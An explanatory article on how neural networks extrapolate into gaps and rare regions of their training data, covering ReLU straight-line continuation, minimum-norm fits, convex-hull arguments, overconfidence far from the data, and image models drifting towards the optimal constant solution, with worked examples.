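# How neural networks behave where they had few or no training examples

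## What training fixes and what it leaves open

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers. Training adjusts those numbers to make the function's outputs match a set of examples. The trained function returns an output for any input in the right format, whether or not the examples included anything like it. A network that sorts photographs into dogs and cats will label a breed missing from its examples as "dog" or "cat", and will do the same with a photograph of a bridge.

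Researchers study this as generalisation, a term that covers two different problems. *Generalization in neural networks* (Rohlfs, 2022) distinguishes between handling new cases from the same population as the training examples and handling cases from a new population. Ordinary test scores measure the first. The subject here is the second, and the running example is the dog-and-cat network trained without some breeds.

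### How a network computes and learns

A network receives its input as a list of numbers. A 32-by-32-pixel colour photograph becomes 3,072 numbers, one for each of three colours at each pixel. Each unit in the first layer multiplies these numbers by adjustable weights, sums the products, adds an adjustable bias and passes the result through a simple nonlinear function. The next layer does the same with the first layer's results. Each layer computes σ(Wx + b), where x is the layer's input, W holds the weights, b holds the biases and σ is the nonlinear function.

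The usual σ in modern networks is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones alone: ReLU(t) = max(t, 0). Some such bend is essential. As Zhao shows in *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a monograph on deep learning theory, two layers without it collapse into one:

W₂(W₁x + b₁) + b₂ = (W₂W₁)x + (W₂b₁ + b₂)

A ReLU network is a continuous function made of flat pieces that meet at creases, and beyond the last crease the function continues in a straight line.

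A classifier's last layer produces one score per possible answer, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. With a dog score d and a cat score c,

P(dog) = exp(d) / (exp(d) + exp(c))

Softmax converts scores of 3 and 1 into a probability of 88% for "dog". The probabilities always sum to one, leaving no probability for "neither". Zhao points out that softmax compares the known classes with one another and does not necessarily measure whether the input belongs to any of them. The network can therefore give one of those classes a high probability even for the bridge. Valdenegro-Toro (2026), in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, trained a network on handwritten digits and then tested it on pictures of clothing. Its outputs were usually more uncertain for the clothing than for the digits, but for some garments the uncertainty was very low.

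Training needs a measure of error, called the loss. For numerical outputs, a common choice is the squared difference between the output and the correct value. For a classifier, it is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the correct label. The 88% above gives a loss of about 0.13 if the animal is a dog and about 2.1 if it is a cat.

Gradient descent then works out, for every weight and bias, whether a slight increase would raise or lower the average loss on the training examples, and moves each one a small step in the direction that lowers it:

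θ ← θ − η∇L(θ)

Here θ stands for all the weights and biases together, ∇L(θ) for the slopes of the loss and η for the size of the step. Training repeats this step many thousands of times. The loss depends only on the network's outputs for the training examples.

### The density-weighted loss

Suppose that some process supplies the photographs: so many Labradors, so many poodles, so many tabby cats, and no Dalmatians. The training distribution is the probability distribution from which the examples come. Write p(x) for its density at the input x, y(x) for the correct answer and ℓ for the loss on a single input. The expected loss of a network f is then

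L(f) = ∫ ℓ(f(x), y(x)) p(x) dx

A network's expected error is its average error over all possible inputs, weighted by how often the data-generating process produces each one. Training minimises the average error over a finite sample, which approximates the expected error.

The support of the training distribution is the set of inputs with positive probability or density. A gap is a region of input space with no training examples, either between covered regions or beyond them. It may lie outside the support, as the Dalmatians do here, or inside it, where a finite sample missed it by chance. When p(x) is zero throughout a region, that region contributes nothing to the expected-loss integral, whatever the network outputs there. If one network classifies every Dalmatian as a dog and another classifies every Dalmatian as a cat, but their outputs are identical on all other photographs, they have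 the same expected loss.

Zhao proves that training data alone cannot guarantee correct labels in the gap. The proof uses two worlds whose labeling rules agree everywhere outside the gap and give opposite answers inside it. Both worlds produce identical training data, so a learning method that uses only those data must produce the same network in both (or the same mix of networks, if it involves chance), and that network is wrong in the gap in at least one of them. People know that Dalmatians are dogs, but that knowledge comes from outside the training photographs. Theorems that guarantee success outside the support must assume something equivalent to such knowledge.

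Unlike a gap, a rare region has some training examples, but so few that they make up only a small share of the training loss. If the collection included a few Dalmatians, the two networks' losses would differ, but only slightly.

These errors matter because, in use, the network also receives photographs from processes other than the one that produced its training data. Under covariate shift, the inputs come from a new distribution, but the correct answer for each input stays the same. For example, Dalmatians may be absent from the training photographs and appear only in use, but the correct answer for them is still "dog". In the integral, a new density q(x) replaces p(x), and errors that didn't count during training begin to count. If people changed which animals they call dogs, the correct answers themselves would change, which is a different problem known as concept shift. Inputs that are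 typical of the training distribution are called in-distribution, and the rest are out-of-distribution. Valdenegro-Toro makes the same distinction using dogs and cats, and describes missing breeds as "holes" in the training set. Foxes and houses are also out-of-distribution, but neither of the network's two possible answers is right for them.

### What fills the gap

Networks that differ only in the gap have the same loss, so something else must determine which one training produces. Inductive bias is whatever makes a learning method produce one function rather than another when both fit the training data equally well. It can come from the network's architecture, the starting values of the weights, the path gradient descent takes, or a penalty the designers add.

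If every spotted animal in the training photographs is a cat, a rule based on spots and a rule based on muzzle shape might fit equally well but give opposite answers for a Dalmatian. Zhao discusses a cleaner example, in which a network learns addition on a clock face from part of the table of sums. The network can reach zero training loss by storing those sums one by one or by computing the general rule, but only the rule gives the missing sums. In some experiments, the network fits the training sums early and gets the missing ones right only much later. A penalty on large weights may help explain the delay, because it keeps changing the weights after the training error has almost vanished, and the rule may need smaller weights than the stored table. Zhao presents this as a plausible mechanism, not a theorem about deep networks.

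Santurkar, Tsipras and Mądry (2020) tested the missing-breeds example in *BREEDS*. They took ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and merged its narrow classes into broad ones such as "bear", "fruit" or "appliance". They then split the narrow classes within each broad class at random into two sets, trained networks on one set and tested them on the other. The networks still had to identify the broad class, but from kinds of bear or fruit that were not in their training set. Accuracy fell by more than 30% in most cases.

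People doing a simplified version of the task were only slightly less accurate on unseen kinds than on familiar ones. They saw groups of training photographs without category names, then sorted photographs of the unseen kinds into one of two groups. On the same two-way task, the best network did better than people on familiar kinds but worse on new ones. The comparison is not quite even, because people have a lifetime of experience with animals and fruit that they can use even without the category names. It does show that the photographs contain enough information to get the answer right.

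When Santurkar and colleagues retrained only the last layer of the networks on photographs of the missing kinds, accuracy rose considerably. This suggests that the earlier layers already computed much of what the task required, though they had never been trained on such photographs, and that part of the error came from how the last layer combined their outputs. Networks trained from start to finish on the missing kinds still did better, so the last layer explains only part of the error.

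### What counts as nearby

A network's reliability does not depend only on whether an input falls between its training examples or beyond them. The distinction is easy to draw when there is a single input. If the training inputs run from 0 to 4 and from 6 to 10, predicting at 5 is interpolation (between covered inputs) and predicting at 12 is extrapolation (beyond them).

With many inputs, a new point is usually said to lie "between" the training points if it falls inside their convex hull, the smallest region that contains all of them and every straight line between two points of the region. For photographs, the hull consists of every pixel-by-pixel blend of the training photographs. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, showed that by this definition interpolation almost never happens once the data have more than about a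 hundred dimensions. They cite a theorem for points spread evenly through a ball in d dimensions. For large d, a new point almost surely falls inside the hull of N earlier points if N is greater than 2^(d/2)/d, and outside it if N is smaller. The threshold is about 11 trillion examples at 100 dimensions, and a number with more than 450 digits at 3,072, the size of the small photograph above.

In high dimensions almost all the volume of a region lies close to its boundary, as *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) explains, so nearly every point lies outside the region that the others surround. A circle partly illustrates this in two dimensions. If straight lines join neighbouring training points on the circle, a new point on the circle falls outside the resulting polygon, however close its neighbours are. Balestriero and colleagues tested a winding curve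 in higher dimensions and found that the number of examples needed to surround new points grew exponentially with the dimension of the smallest flat space containing the curve, even though one number is enough to locate a point on it.

Replacing pixels with a network's internal description of a photograph did not help either. The researchers took a network trained on ImageNet that represents each photograph as 512 numbers, and selected some of those numbers at random. With 10 numbers, 90% of the ImageNet test photographs lay inside the hull of the training set. The share fell to 26% with 20 numbers and 1% with 30.

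This makes the hull a poor guide to reliability. New photographs of a Labrador and a Dalmatian both lie outside it, but the network handles Labradors well.

Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, replied that a space of 512 dimensions, or even 30, is the wrong one to look in. He trained image classifiers whose last hidden layer had 128 units, then trained a second network to compress those 128 values into a few numbers and reconstruct them. Eight numbers, sometimes four, were enough to preserve the classifier's accuracy, and in that smaller space nearly all the test images lay inside the hull of the training images. Balestriero and colleagues had already warned that compression can make points appear to lie inside the hull when they don't. They took the corners of a high-dimensional cube, none of which lies inside the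 hull of the others, and found that none of eight standard methods for plotting such data in two dimensions preserved this property. Unlike those methods, Bonnasse-Gahot's compression at least has to keep the information the classifier needs.

Bonnasse-Gahot also found that distance to the nearest training example predicted whether a network answered correctly, which makes the dispute about hulls less important. When each image was represented by 16 numbers, about half the test images fell inside the hull, which allowed a comparison between the two halves. The networks were more often wrong on images far from every training example, even inside the hull, and usually right on images close to one, even outside it. These were small networks tested on two simple image collections, and in the weakest of the networks the pattern did not hold for every measure of distance.

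It is useful to ask how far an input lies from the training data, but the answer depends on the representation used to measure the distance. *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials* (Li, Rubungo and colleagues, 2024) gives the clearest evidence. The researchers trained models to predict the energy released or absorbed when a material forms from its elements, each time leaving out a whole group of materials, such as everything containing magnesium. Across more than 700 such tests, most of the predictions were good. To a chemist, leaving out magnesium and leaving out oxygen create the same kind of gap in the data, but only the oxygen gap was large in a network's internal representation. There, 76% of the omitted magnesium materials fell in regions full of training data, while 87% of the omitted oxygen materials fell outside such regions, where the predictions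 explained almost none of the variation.

How the input described each element also mattered. Most of the models received properties such as an element's row and column in the periodic table, which place magnesium close to similar elements. A language model that treated each element's name as a separate symbol did worst on most of the tests that left out a single element, although it did well on familiar materials. Adding more data of the kind already in the training set did not reliably help. When Li and colleagues enlarged a training set without hydrogen from ten thousand materials to a million, the error on materials with hydrogen rose fivefold.

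The coverage estimates came from a two-dimensional map of the kind that Balestriero and colleagues distrust, and they tracked the errors only on average. A more basic difficulty is that a network's internal representation is itself a product of training, so whether a Dalmatian lies near the other dogs in that representation has to be tested on the trained network.

The eight cases that follow test whether a network's output in a gap or rare region of its training data is a fallback output, meaning something learned elsewhere and produced in place of the correct answer, and how far a few added examples correct it. The cases start with a network with a single input, where the whole gap can be plotted on a graph, and end with current image generators and language models.

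## A one-input network with a gap in its data

A graph can show everything a network with one input and one output does, including where it had no training examples. In this first case, the correct output is y = x², so anyone can check the values by hand.

### Where the creases go

With one hidden layer of n units, a ReLU network computes

f(x) = c + a₁ReLU(w₁x + b₁) + … + aₙReLU(wₙx + bₙ)

Each unit's output is zero on one side of its breakpoint, x = −b/w, and a straight line on the other. Crossing the breakpoint from left to right changes the slope of f by a|w|. The slope is constant between neighbouring breakpoints, so n units give at most n creases and n + 1 straight pieces. Extra layers can add pieces, but the number remains finite, so there is always a last crease on each side.

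Gradient descent moves a breakpoint only if the move affects the loss on the training examples. In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) fitted x² between −3 and 3 with networks of twelve hidden units. When they increased the number of evenly spaced training points from 5 to 150, the number of breakpoints in use rose only from 10 to 12, but the error fell from 0.40 to 0.05, mostly because the breakpoints were better placed.

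A breakpoint outside the data may not move during training. In *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization*, Guo, He and Morel (2026) fitted the line y = 2x + 1 with six ReLU units, using inputs from 0 to 1.98. When all six breakpoints started at 1, training adjusted all of them and the test error fell steadily. They then started one breakpoint at 2, just past the last training input. That unit output zero for every training example, so changing its weights had no effect on the loss, and gradient descent left its breakpoint at 2. For test inputs above 2, the unit switched on with weights that training had never adjusted, and the test error stayed higher than in the first run. A penalty on large weights would gradually remove the bend at 2, because shrinking that unit's weights doesn't increase the training loss.

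### Past the last training point

Suppose the training examples lie at the whole numbers from −3 to 3, and the network joins them with straight pieces. The slopes of the pieces are −5, −3, −1, 1, 3 and 5. The last piece runs from (2, 4) to (3, 9) and continues for ever at slope 5:

f(6) = 9 + 5 × (6 − 3) = 24

The correct answer at x = 6 is 36. At x = 10 the network outputs 44, and the correct answer is 100. The fallback output here continues the nearest trend. Denser data would help only a little. Rocha and colleagues point out that even if the last piece had the curve's slope at x = 3, which is 6, it would continue as 6x − 9 and give 27 at x = 6.

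*How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) proves a version of this for any number of inputs. Along any direction away from the origin, the slope of the network's output approaches a constant, and the remaining difference shrinks at least as fast as one over the distance. A finite number of pieces already guarantees that the output eventually becomes straight, and the theorem adds how soon. It covers ReLU networks with one hidden layer in the neural tangent kernel regime, an idealised setting where the layer is infinitely wide and the training steps are infinitesimally small.

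Experiments with ordinary networks of various depths and widths agreed with it. Outside the training range, a straight line always accounted for more than 99% of the variation in the output along a given direction, and this nearly straight-line behavior often began at the edge of the data. The networks therefore failed to extrapolate squares, cosines and square roots.

### Inside the gap

If we remove the training points at −1, 0 and 1, we are left with (−3, 9), (−2, 4), (2, 4) and (3, 9). A network can fit these four points perfectly whatever it outputs for inputs between −2 and 2. To narrow down the possibilities, we can assume that training also keeps the weights small, as it does under weight decay, which penalizes the squares of the weights.

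Savarese, Evron and colleagues (2019), in *How do infinite width bounded norm networks look in function space?*, worked out which functions such a penalty favours. They define the cost of a network with one hidden layer as half the sum of its squared weights, leaving out the biases. The lowest cost at which a network of any width can compute a function f is

R(f) = max( ∫ |f″(x)| dx , |f′(−∞) + f′(+∞)| )

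For a function made of straight pieces, the integral is the sum of the sizes of its creases, where a crease's size is the absolute change in slope. The second term is the absolute value of the sum of the two end slopes. A unit with weights w and a makes a crease of size |aw| and adds (w² + a²)/2 to the weight penalty, which is never less than |aw|. The two are equal when |w| = |a|, and the weights can always be rescaled to meet this condition without changing the function. The smallest penalty for making a crease therefore equals the crease's size.

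Straight lines joining the four points have slopes of −5, 0 and 5, so the slope changes by a total of 10. No fit can have a smaller total, because the slope must average −5 between the first two points and 5 between the last two. Many other fits also have a total of 10, because the slope can rise from −5 to 5 in any steps as long as it never falls. The straight-line fit is flat across the gap and outputs 4 at x = 0. Another fit keeps the slope of −5 until x = 0 and then turns sharply upwards, so it outputs 4 − 5 × 2 = −6 at that point. Fits with a total of 10 can output any value from −6 to 4 at x = 0. This range includes the correct value, 0, but minimising the total change in slope does not favour it.

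Hanin (2021), in *Ridgeless Interpolation with Shallow ReLU Networks in 1D*, gives a general description of the least-cost fits. Put the m training points in order and compute the slopes of the lines that join them, along with the direction in which the data bend at each interior point:

sᵢ = (yᵢ₊₁ − yᵢ) / (xᵢ₊₁ − xᵢ),  εᵢ = sign(sᵢ − sᵢ₋₁)

Hanin proves that every least-cost fit follows the straight lines joining neighbouring training points before the second point and after the second-to-last. Elsewhere, the fit's shape between two neighbouring points depends on how the joined-up dots bend at each. If they bend in opposite directions, or do not bend at one or both points, the fit is straight. If they bend upwards at both, the fit is convex (its slope never falls) and lies on or below the joining line. If they bend downwards at both, the fit is concave (its slope never rises) and lies on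 or above the line. A fit is least-cost exactly when its total change of slope equals that of the joined-up dots.

In the four-point example, the data bend upwards at both −2 and 2, so the fit must be convex in the gap, with a slope of −5 to the left of the gap and 5 to the right. This gives the range from −6 to 4. The theorem also implies that in the earlier seven-point example, every least-cost fit outputs 24 at x = 6, regardless of its shape between the points.

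Adding the training point (0, 0) fixes the output at 0 and narrows the range elsewhere:

| Training inputs | Possible outputs at x = 0 | Possible outputs at x = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| −3, −2, 2, 3 | −6 to 4 | −1 to 4 |
| −3, −2, 0, 2, 3 | 0 | −1 to 2 |
| Correct answer | 0 | 1 |

At x = 1, the upper limit drops to 2, the height of the new line joining (0, 0) and (2, 4). The lower limit comes from extending the line of slope 5 backwards from (2, 4), which the added point does not change. Adding one example in the middle of the gap therefore reduces the largest possible error at x = 1 from 3 to 2.

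Hanin's theorem also guarantees that if the true function is never steeper than L, the error of a least-cost fit is at most 2L times the distance to the nearest training point. So with a single input, distance from the data is a sound guide to how large the error can be. The new point at 0 halves the greatest distance within the gap, which halves the maximum of the bound there. Past the last training point, both the distance and the bound grow without limit.

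Something else must determine which function in the range a network learns. Savarese and colleagues trained two networks, with 20 and 100 hidden units, on the same ten points with a small weight penalty. Both reached the lowest possible cost, yet they computed different functions.

Small changes to the penalty can also affect which fit is chosen. *Penalising the biases in norm regularisation enforces sparsity* (2023) examines a penalty that includes the biases. A crease at x then adds its size multiplied by √(1 + x²), which makes the fit with the smallest penalty unique and favours few creases. In the four-point example, the sharp V, with a single crease of size 10 at x = 0, has a penalty of 10, while the flat fit, with creases of size 5 at −2 and 2, has a penalty of about 22. The paper suggests that a preference for few creases helps explain why neural networks generalise well. That may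 often be so, but in this example it selects the sharp V, which outputs −6 at x = 0, further from the truth than any other fit in the range.

Even the straight continuation past the data depends on such details. If the training points lie on a line of slope 2, the formula of Savarese and colleagues gives a penalty of 4 for continuing the line forever, but only 2 for bending to a slope of 1 on both sides of the data. Hanin avoids this by adding a linear term to the network that the penalty does not cover, which he says is not standard practice but makes the mathematics cleaner.

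None of these three results shows that gradient descent finds a fit with the smallest weight penalty. Hanin thinks this is plausible if the penalty's strength shrinks towards zero during training, but leaves it as an open problem. He cites earlier work that arrived at the same set of functions by adding random noise to the labels during training.

### When the continuation is correct

Continuing in a straight line beyond the training data is correct if the true function is straight there. Xu and colleagues proved that their idealised network learns a linear function everywhere, given enough examples, if the training inputs cover every direction from the origin. With one input, this requires examples on both sides of zero. In their experiments, the error was much larger when some of the inputs were always positive or never varied. The network of Guo and colleagues, which failed on a straight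 line, was far from these conditions because it had only six units and none of its training inputs were negative.

According to Rocha and colleagues, a ReLU network also extrapolates |x|, which has two straight pieces and a corner at 0, with almost no error if its training range includes the corner. In their account, the network must be able to represent the true function exactly, and the training data must determine which of the representable functions is the true one. A ReLU network can represent a sawtooth with fifty teeth, but training it on three of them leaves the other forty-seven undetermined.

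A network's activation function affects which functions it can extrapolate. When Xu and colleagues replaced the ReLU with a function that squares its input, a two-layer network extrapolated quadratic functions well, but a four-layer network did not, because repeated squaring produces higher powers.

They also tested this idea on harder problems, using graph neural networks. These networks store some numbers for each node of a graph and repeatedly update them from the numbers at neighbouring nodes, with a small ordinary network doing the calculation. One task was to find the length of the shortest path to a node. A standard algorithm, Bellman–Ford, solves it by repeating the step

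dₖ(u) = min over neighbours v of [ dₖ₋₁(v) + w(v, u) ]

where dₖ(u) is the shortest distance to node u in at most k steps and w(v, u) is the length of the connection from v to u. If the architecture already takes the minimum over neighbours, the trainable part only has to learn addition, which is linear. If the architecture adds up the contributions of the neighbours instead, as is more common, the trainable part has to produce the minimum itself. On graphs with unfamiliar sizes, structures and connection lengths, networks with a built-in minimum extrapolated well and those with sums did not. The choice mattered much less on graphs like the training ones. The training data still had to be varied enough, and errors were higher after training on very sparse or very dense graphs.

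For a third task, predicting how objects move under gravity, Xu and colleagues changed the input instead. They gave the network the main nonlinear part of the gravitational formula, already calculated for each pair of objects. The network could in principle have computed these values from the masses and positions, but supplying the values directly helped it extrapolate better to unfamiliar masses and distances. In all of these successes, the designers knew the form of the answer and built part of it in, which Xu and colleagues acknowledge often takes expertise in the problem.

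Rocha and colleagues claim more generally that a model generalises outside its training distribution only when it computes something with the same structure as the process that produced the data. To illustrate this, they trained models on sin(x² + y²) at distances between 1 and 2.2 from the origin and tested them at distances between 2.2 and 4. An ensemble of six neural networks had an average error above 4, although the true values all lie between −1 and 1. A program that searched through formulas recovered the exact expression.

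Given the formula, the training data determined the answers at 56% of the distant test points, because the sine function repeats. On average, these points were further from the training data than the rest. Distance is a useful warning sign for a network that interpolates between nearby examples, but much less useful for a model that has found the formula.

The comparison favoured the search program because its building blocks included the sine function. When Rocha and colleagues removed that function, the program returned a wrong formula. They also say that their criterion is not a theorem. The criterion is strict, and many applications do not need exactness. For example, the materials models that Li and colleagues tested predicted most of the omitted groups well, although, as far as anyone knows, they did not compute the underlying physics exactly.

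### Outputs that level off

Straight-line growth comes from ReLU and similar units. A sigmoid unit, σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ), flattens towards 0 on one side and 1 on the other, so a network of sigmoid units eventually levels off. When Rocha and colleagues trained one on x² between −3 and 3, its output flattened at about 20 on one side and 23 on the other. These values depend on the weights of the units still switched on at each end and have no special meaning for x².

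The GELU, a smooth relative of the ReLU that is common in language models, approaches zero on one side and a straight line on the other. A network of GELUs usually contains some units that grow to the left and others that grow to the right, so its output can grow in both directions. In the same experiment, the GELU network's output grew on both sides, to roughly 1,100 and 1,200 at a distance of 200 from zero, where the correct answer is 40,000. Of 15 such networks, 14 behaved this way. Networks with many inputs and layers that rescale their values often drift towards an average answer instead, as the image models in the next case do.

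Gaussian processes, a statistical method for fitting curves, usually return to a value chosen in advance. The user picks a prior mean μ, which is the prediction before any data arrive, and a kernel k, which measures how similar two inputs are. The prediction is then

f(x) = μ + α₁k(x, x₁) + … + α_N k(x, x_N)

with coefficients α that make it fit the training examples. A common kernel is k(x, x′) = exp(−(x − x′)²/2), which falls quickly towards zero as the inputs move apart. Far from the data every term vanishes and only μ remains. With μ = 0 and the seven training points from earlier, the prediction at x = 6 is about 0.1, even further from 36 than the ReLU network's 24. The advantage is that the method also reports an uncertainty, which rises back to its original level away from the data.

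The idealised ReLU network of Xu and colleagues predicts with a formula of the same form. Its kernel grows as the input moves away from the origin, so its output continues in a straight line instead of returning to μ, as the Gaussian process does.

Guo and colleagues build on a related formula for networks of ordinary width, which the computer scientist Pedro Domingos published in 2020. When gradient descent adjusts the weights to reduce the error on a training example xₙ, the output at another input x changes too. The size of the change depends on

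K(x, xₙ) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(xₙ)

where ∇f(x) lists how much the output at x responds to each weight. Adding up these changes over the whole of training gives the final output at x: its starting value plus a weighted contribution from every training example. Domingos assumed infinitely small training steps that use all the data at once. Guo and colleagues extend the result, approximately and on average, to the random batches and larger steps of normal training.

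In their experiments, this measure of similarity developed as the network learned the task. After they trained a network on handwritten digits, examples of the same digit were similar by this measure and examples of different digits were not. When they trained a network only on the digits 0 to 4, the unseen digits 5 to 9 did not form separate groups. Letters had uniformly low similarity to the digits.

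Guo and colleagues conclude that such networks mainly memorise and interpolate. Their results are a little more favourable, since a network trained on handwriting recognised seven of the ten printed digits fairly well. The formula also applies to networks that generalise correctly, so the formula alone is not enough to conclude that a network will fail. The proofs assume smooth units, so they do not cover the ReLUs used in several of the experiments.

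### Confidence far from the data

For a classifier, straight-line continuation has a further consequence: the probability of one class generally approaches 100%. Suppose the dog-and-cat network has a single input x, and that beyond the last crease its dog score exceeds its cat score by mx + r. Softmax then gives

P(dog) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(mx + r)))

With m = 1 and r = 0, the probability of "dog" is 88% at x = 2 and 99.995% at x = 10. If m is negative, the probability of "cat" rises with x in the same way. The probability stays constant only if m is exactly zero.

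Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved this for any number of inputs and classes. A ReLU network divides its input space into finitely many convex regions and computes a linear function on each. Start from an input x and multiply it by an ever larger number t. The path is straight, so it cannot leave a convex region and come back, and after finitely many changes it stays in one region for good. There the score of class k is t(vₖ · x) + aₖ, for some fixed vₖ and aₖ. If class j has the largest value of vₖ · x, its probability is

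P(j) = 1 / (1 + Σ exp( t(vₖ − vⱼ) · x + aₖ − aⱼ ))

where the sum runs over all the other classes. Every exponent falls towards minus infinity as t grows, so the probability approaches 1. The theorem requires that no two classes have the same v in any region, which is almost always true of a trained network, and it holds for almost every direction.

Hein and colleagues tested this by multiplying the pixel values of random noise images until a classifier was 99.9% confident. The typical factor was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits and 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Most of the resulting images had pixel values above the permitted range, and the theorem does not strictly apply to inputs with a limited range. But when the researchers cut the values back to that range, about 99% of the images still received a confidence above 95%.

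Hein and colleagues also analysed radial basis function networks, which avoid this overconfidence. Their scores are sums of bumps centred on the training examples. Far from all the examples, every score approaches zero, and softmax gives each of K classes a probability close to 1/K. A Gaussian process similarly returns to its prior mean far from its data.

They then tried to correct the ReLU networks by filling half of each training batch with noise images and penalising any confident answer on them or on slightly altered versions chosen to provoke confidence. Accuracy on ordinary test images did not fall. The CIFAR-10 network's average confidence on noise fell from 83% to 10%, the lowest possible with ten classes, and its confidence on photographs of house numbers fell from 80% to 26%. On CIFAR-100, a similar collection of small photographs with different classes, its confidence stayed at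 76%. Multiplying a noise image's pixel values by a large enough factor still produced 99.9% confidence, although the typical factor needed rose from 8 to 45.

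## Image models that fall back on the average answer

A ReLU classifier can become almost certain of one class far from its training data, but classifiers often become less certain on unfamiliar photographs. *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) tested networks on increasingly unfamiliar images and text. The outputs usually drifted towards a constant answer, close to the best one a network could give without using its input.

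### The optimal constant solution

The optimal constant solution is the single output that minimises average training loss when the network ignores the input. For training labels y₁ to y_N,

f* = the constant f that minimises (1/N) Σ ℓ(f, yᵢ)

Suppose that 70% of a classifier's training labels are A and 30% are B. If the network gives A the same probability p for every input, its average loss under cross-entropy (the negative logarithm of the correct label's probability) is

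−0.7 ln p − 0.3 ln(1 − p)

The loss is lowest where 0.7/p = 0.3/(1 − p), which gives p = 0.7. It is 0.61 there, compared with 0.69 at p = 0.5 and 1.39 at p = 0.99. So for cross-entropy, the optimal constant solution matches the label frequencies. A classifier that falls back on it completely will give every unfamiliar input the label A, with 70% confidence.

For squared error, the solution is the average label, which is 0.7 if A counts as 1 and B as 0. Kang and colleagues also used a loss for networks that predict a number and its uncertainty, as a mean μ and a standard deviation σ:

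ℓ = ln σ² + (y − μ)²/σ²

The best constants here are the mean and standard deviation of the training labels. With the same 1s and 0s, they are 0.7 and √(0.7 × 0.3), or about 0.46.

### Measuring the drift

The experiments used eight datasets:

| Training data | Unfamiliar test data |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | Digitally corrupted photographs |
| ImageNet photographs (200 classes) | Sketches and artistic renditions |
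| Product images of furniture | Other photographs, clip art and art |
| BREEDS, living things | New kinds within the same broad classes |
| BREEDS, objects | New kinds within the same broad classes |
| Skin-lesion images | Images from patients in other countries |
| Faces labelled by age | Blurred faces |
| Amazon reviews | Reviews by other users |

The image models were convolutional networks, which apply the same small sets of weights across the whole image. The only transformer was DistilBERT, a small model that classified the reviews. Current language models are also transformers.

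Kang and colleagues scored how far a test set had shifted from the training set by training a second, simple classifier to tell the two sets' inputs apart. For images, this classifier used features from an existing ImageNet network. The score is the average probability the classifier gives that the test inputs came from the test set. It is 0.5 if the classifier cannot tell the two sets apart and 1 if it separates them perfectly. A high score does not always mean a hard test, because a test set containing only one familiar kind of training image would also be easy to tell apart from the full training set.

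For probabilities, they measured the distance from the optimal constant solution with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D = Σ P(k) ln( P(k) / P*(k) )

where P(k) is the network's probability for class k and P*(k) is the constant solution's. In the 70/30 example, a prediction of 99% A is at a distance of 0.31, and one of 75% A is at 0.006. A prediction of 99% B is at 1.14, so a test set with more Bs could look further from the constant solution even if the network were equally confident on both classes. The measure therefore works only when the test sets have similar mixes of labels, as Kang and colleagues note. For squared error, they used the squared distance.

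For all three losses, the outputs were generally closer to the constant solution on test sets with higher shift scores. The networks that predict their own uncertainty predicted more of it on unfamiliar inputs, as the constant solution requires. If the outputs were merely getting smaller, the predicted uncertainty should have fallen.

The evidence from reviews is weaker than the rest. To make the shift larger, the researchers kept only the test reviews that the model had misclassified. Classifiers tend to be less confident when they are wrong, so this selection could itself have brought the outputs closer to the average.

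### Why the input's signal shrinks

A layer takes a vector φ and computes σ(Wφ + b). The size of Wφ depends on the length of φ and on how well φ lines up with the rows of W. For example, a unit with weights (3, 0) and a bias of 0.5 outputs 6.5 for φ = (2, 0), but only the bias, 0.5, for φ = (0, 2), which has the same length.

Kang and colleagues looked for this effect in networks trained on handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10. They found the directions that a late layer's weights W amplify most, and calculated how much of the layer's input φ lay along them. The share fell as they rotated the digits or added noise to the photographs. Wφ also shrank in the later layers, and the effect grew as the signal passed through more layers. A larger ImageNet network behaved the same way on sketches and artistic renditions.

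When Wφ is close to zero, the layer outputs approximately σ(b), which is the same for every input. The rest of the network turns this into a constant output. The researchers calculated this constant output for late layers of their networks, and it closely matched the optimal constant solution.

A simple case shows why the biases might store the average answer. Suppose that a network trained with squared error ends in w · φ + b. Training can no longer improve b once the average prediction equals the average label, so

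b = average label − average of w · φ

If the contributions w · φ cancel over the training set, b equals the average label. They don't have to cancel, so the close match between b and the average label is an experimental finding.

The paper also considers two classes, labelled +1 and −1, and a network with a single bias added at the end. It proves that the trained bias is proportional to the sum of the labels of the margin points, which are the training examples that the network classifies correctly by the smallest margin. If 70% of these points are As, the bias favours A, but the result doesn't determine how strongly. The margin points also need not have the same mix of labels as the whole training set.

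The main theorem covers homogeneous ReLU networks, which have no biases, so that multiplying all the weights by a constant multiplies the output by a power of it. It assumes two classes, an exponential loss and infinitesimally small training steps. It also assumes that some smaller network can fit every training example with a margin of at least 1. Training a deeper and wider network then leads to weight matrices that each respond almost entirely to one direction. If the features of unfamiliar inputs have an average size of at most ε along that direction in any one layer, the average size of the output is at most about

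C₀( ε + C₂^(−1/L) √((L + 1)/L) )

where L is the number of layers and C₀ and C₂ are constants.

Kang and colleagues hypothesize that unfamiliar inputs miss the direction, but the theorem does not prove this. The second term remains even when ε is zero, and in very deep networks it approaches 1, the same size as the margin on the training examples. The measurements are therefore better evidence for the mechanism than the theorem is.

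Later work supports the shrinking. Ding, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection with Extended Logit Normalization*, trained a CIFAR-10 classifier with only two features before its last layer, so they could plot the features directly. Photographs of house numbers clustered near the origin, where both features are zero. *Heads collapse, features stay* (2025) proves that, with weight decay, inputs from unseen classes approach the origin in an idealised late stage of training, when all the examples of a class have nearly the same features. The proof relies on the paper's own definition of out-of-distribution.

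### When confidence rises instead

Hein and colleagues' overconfidence theorem can hold for a network that also drifts towards the average answer, because the two effects come from different changes to the input. Multiplying an image's pixel values by a large number lengthens the vector φ without turning it away from the directions that the weights amplify, so confidence rises. Replacing a photograph with a sketch changes the direction of φ while the pixel values stay in their normal range. If this shrinks the signal, softmax returns roughly the label frequencies.

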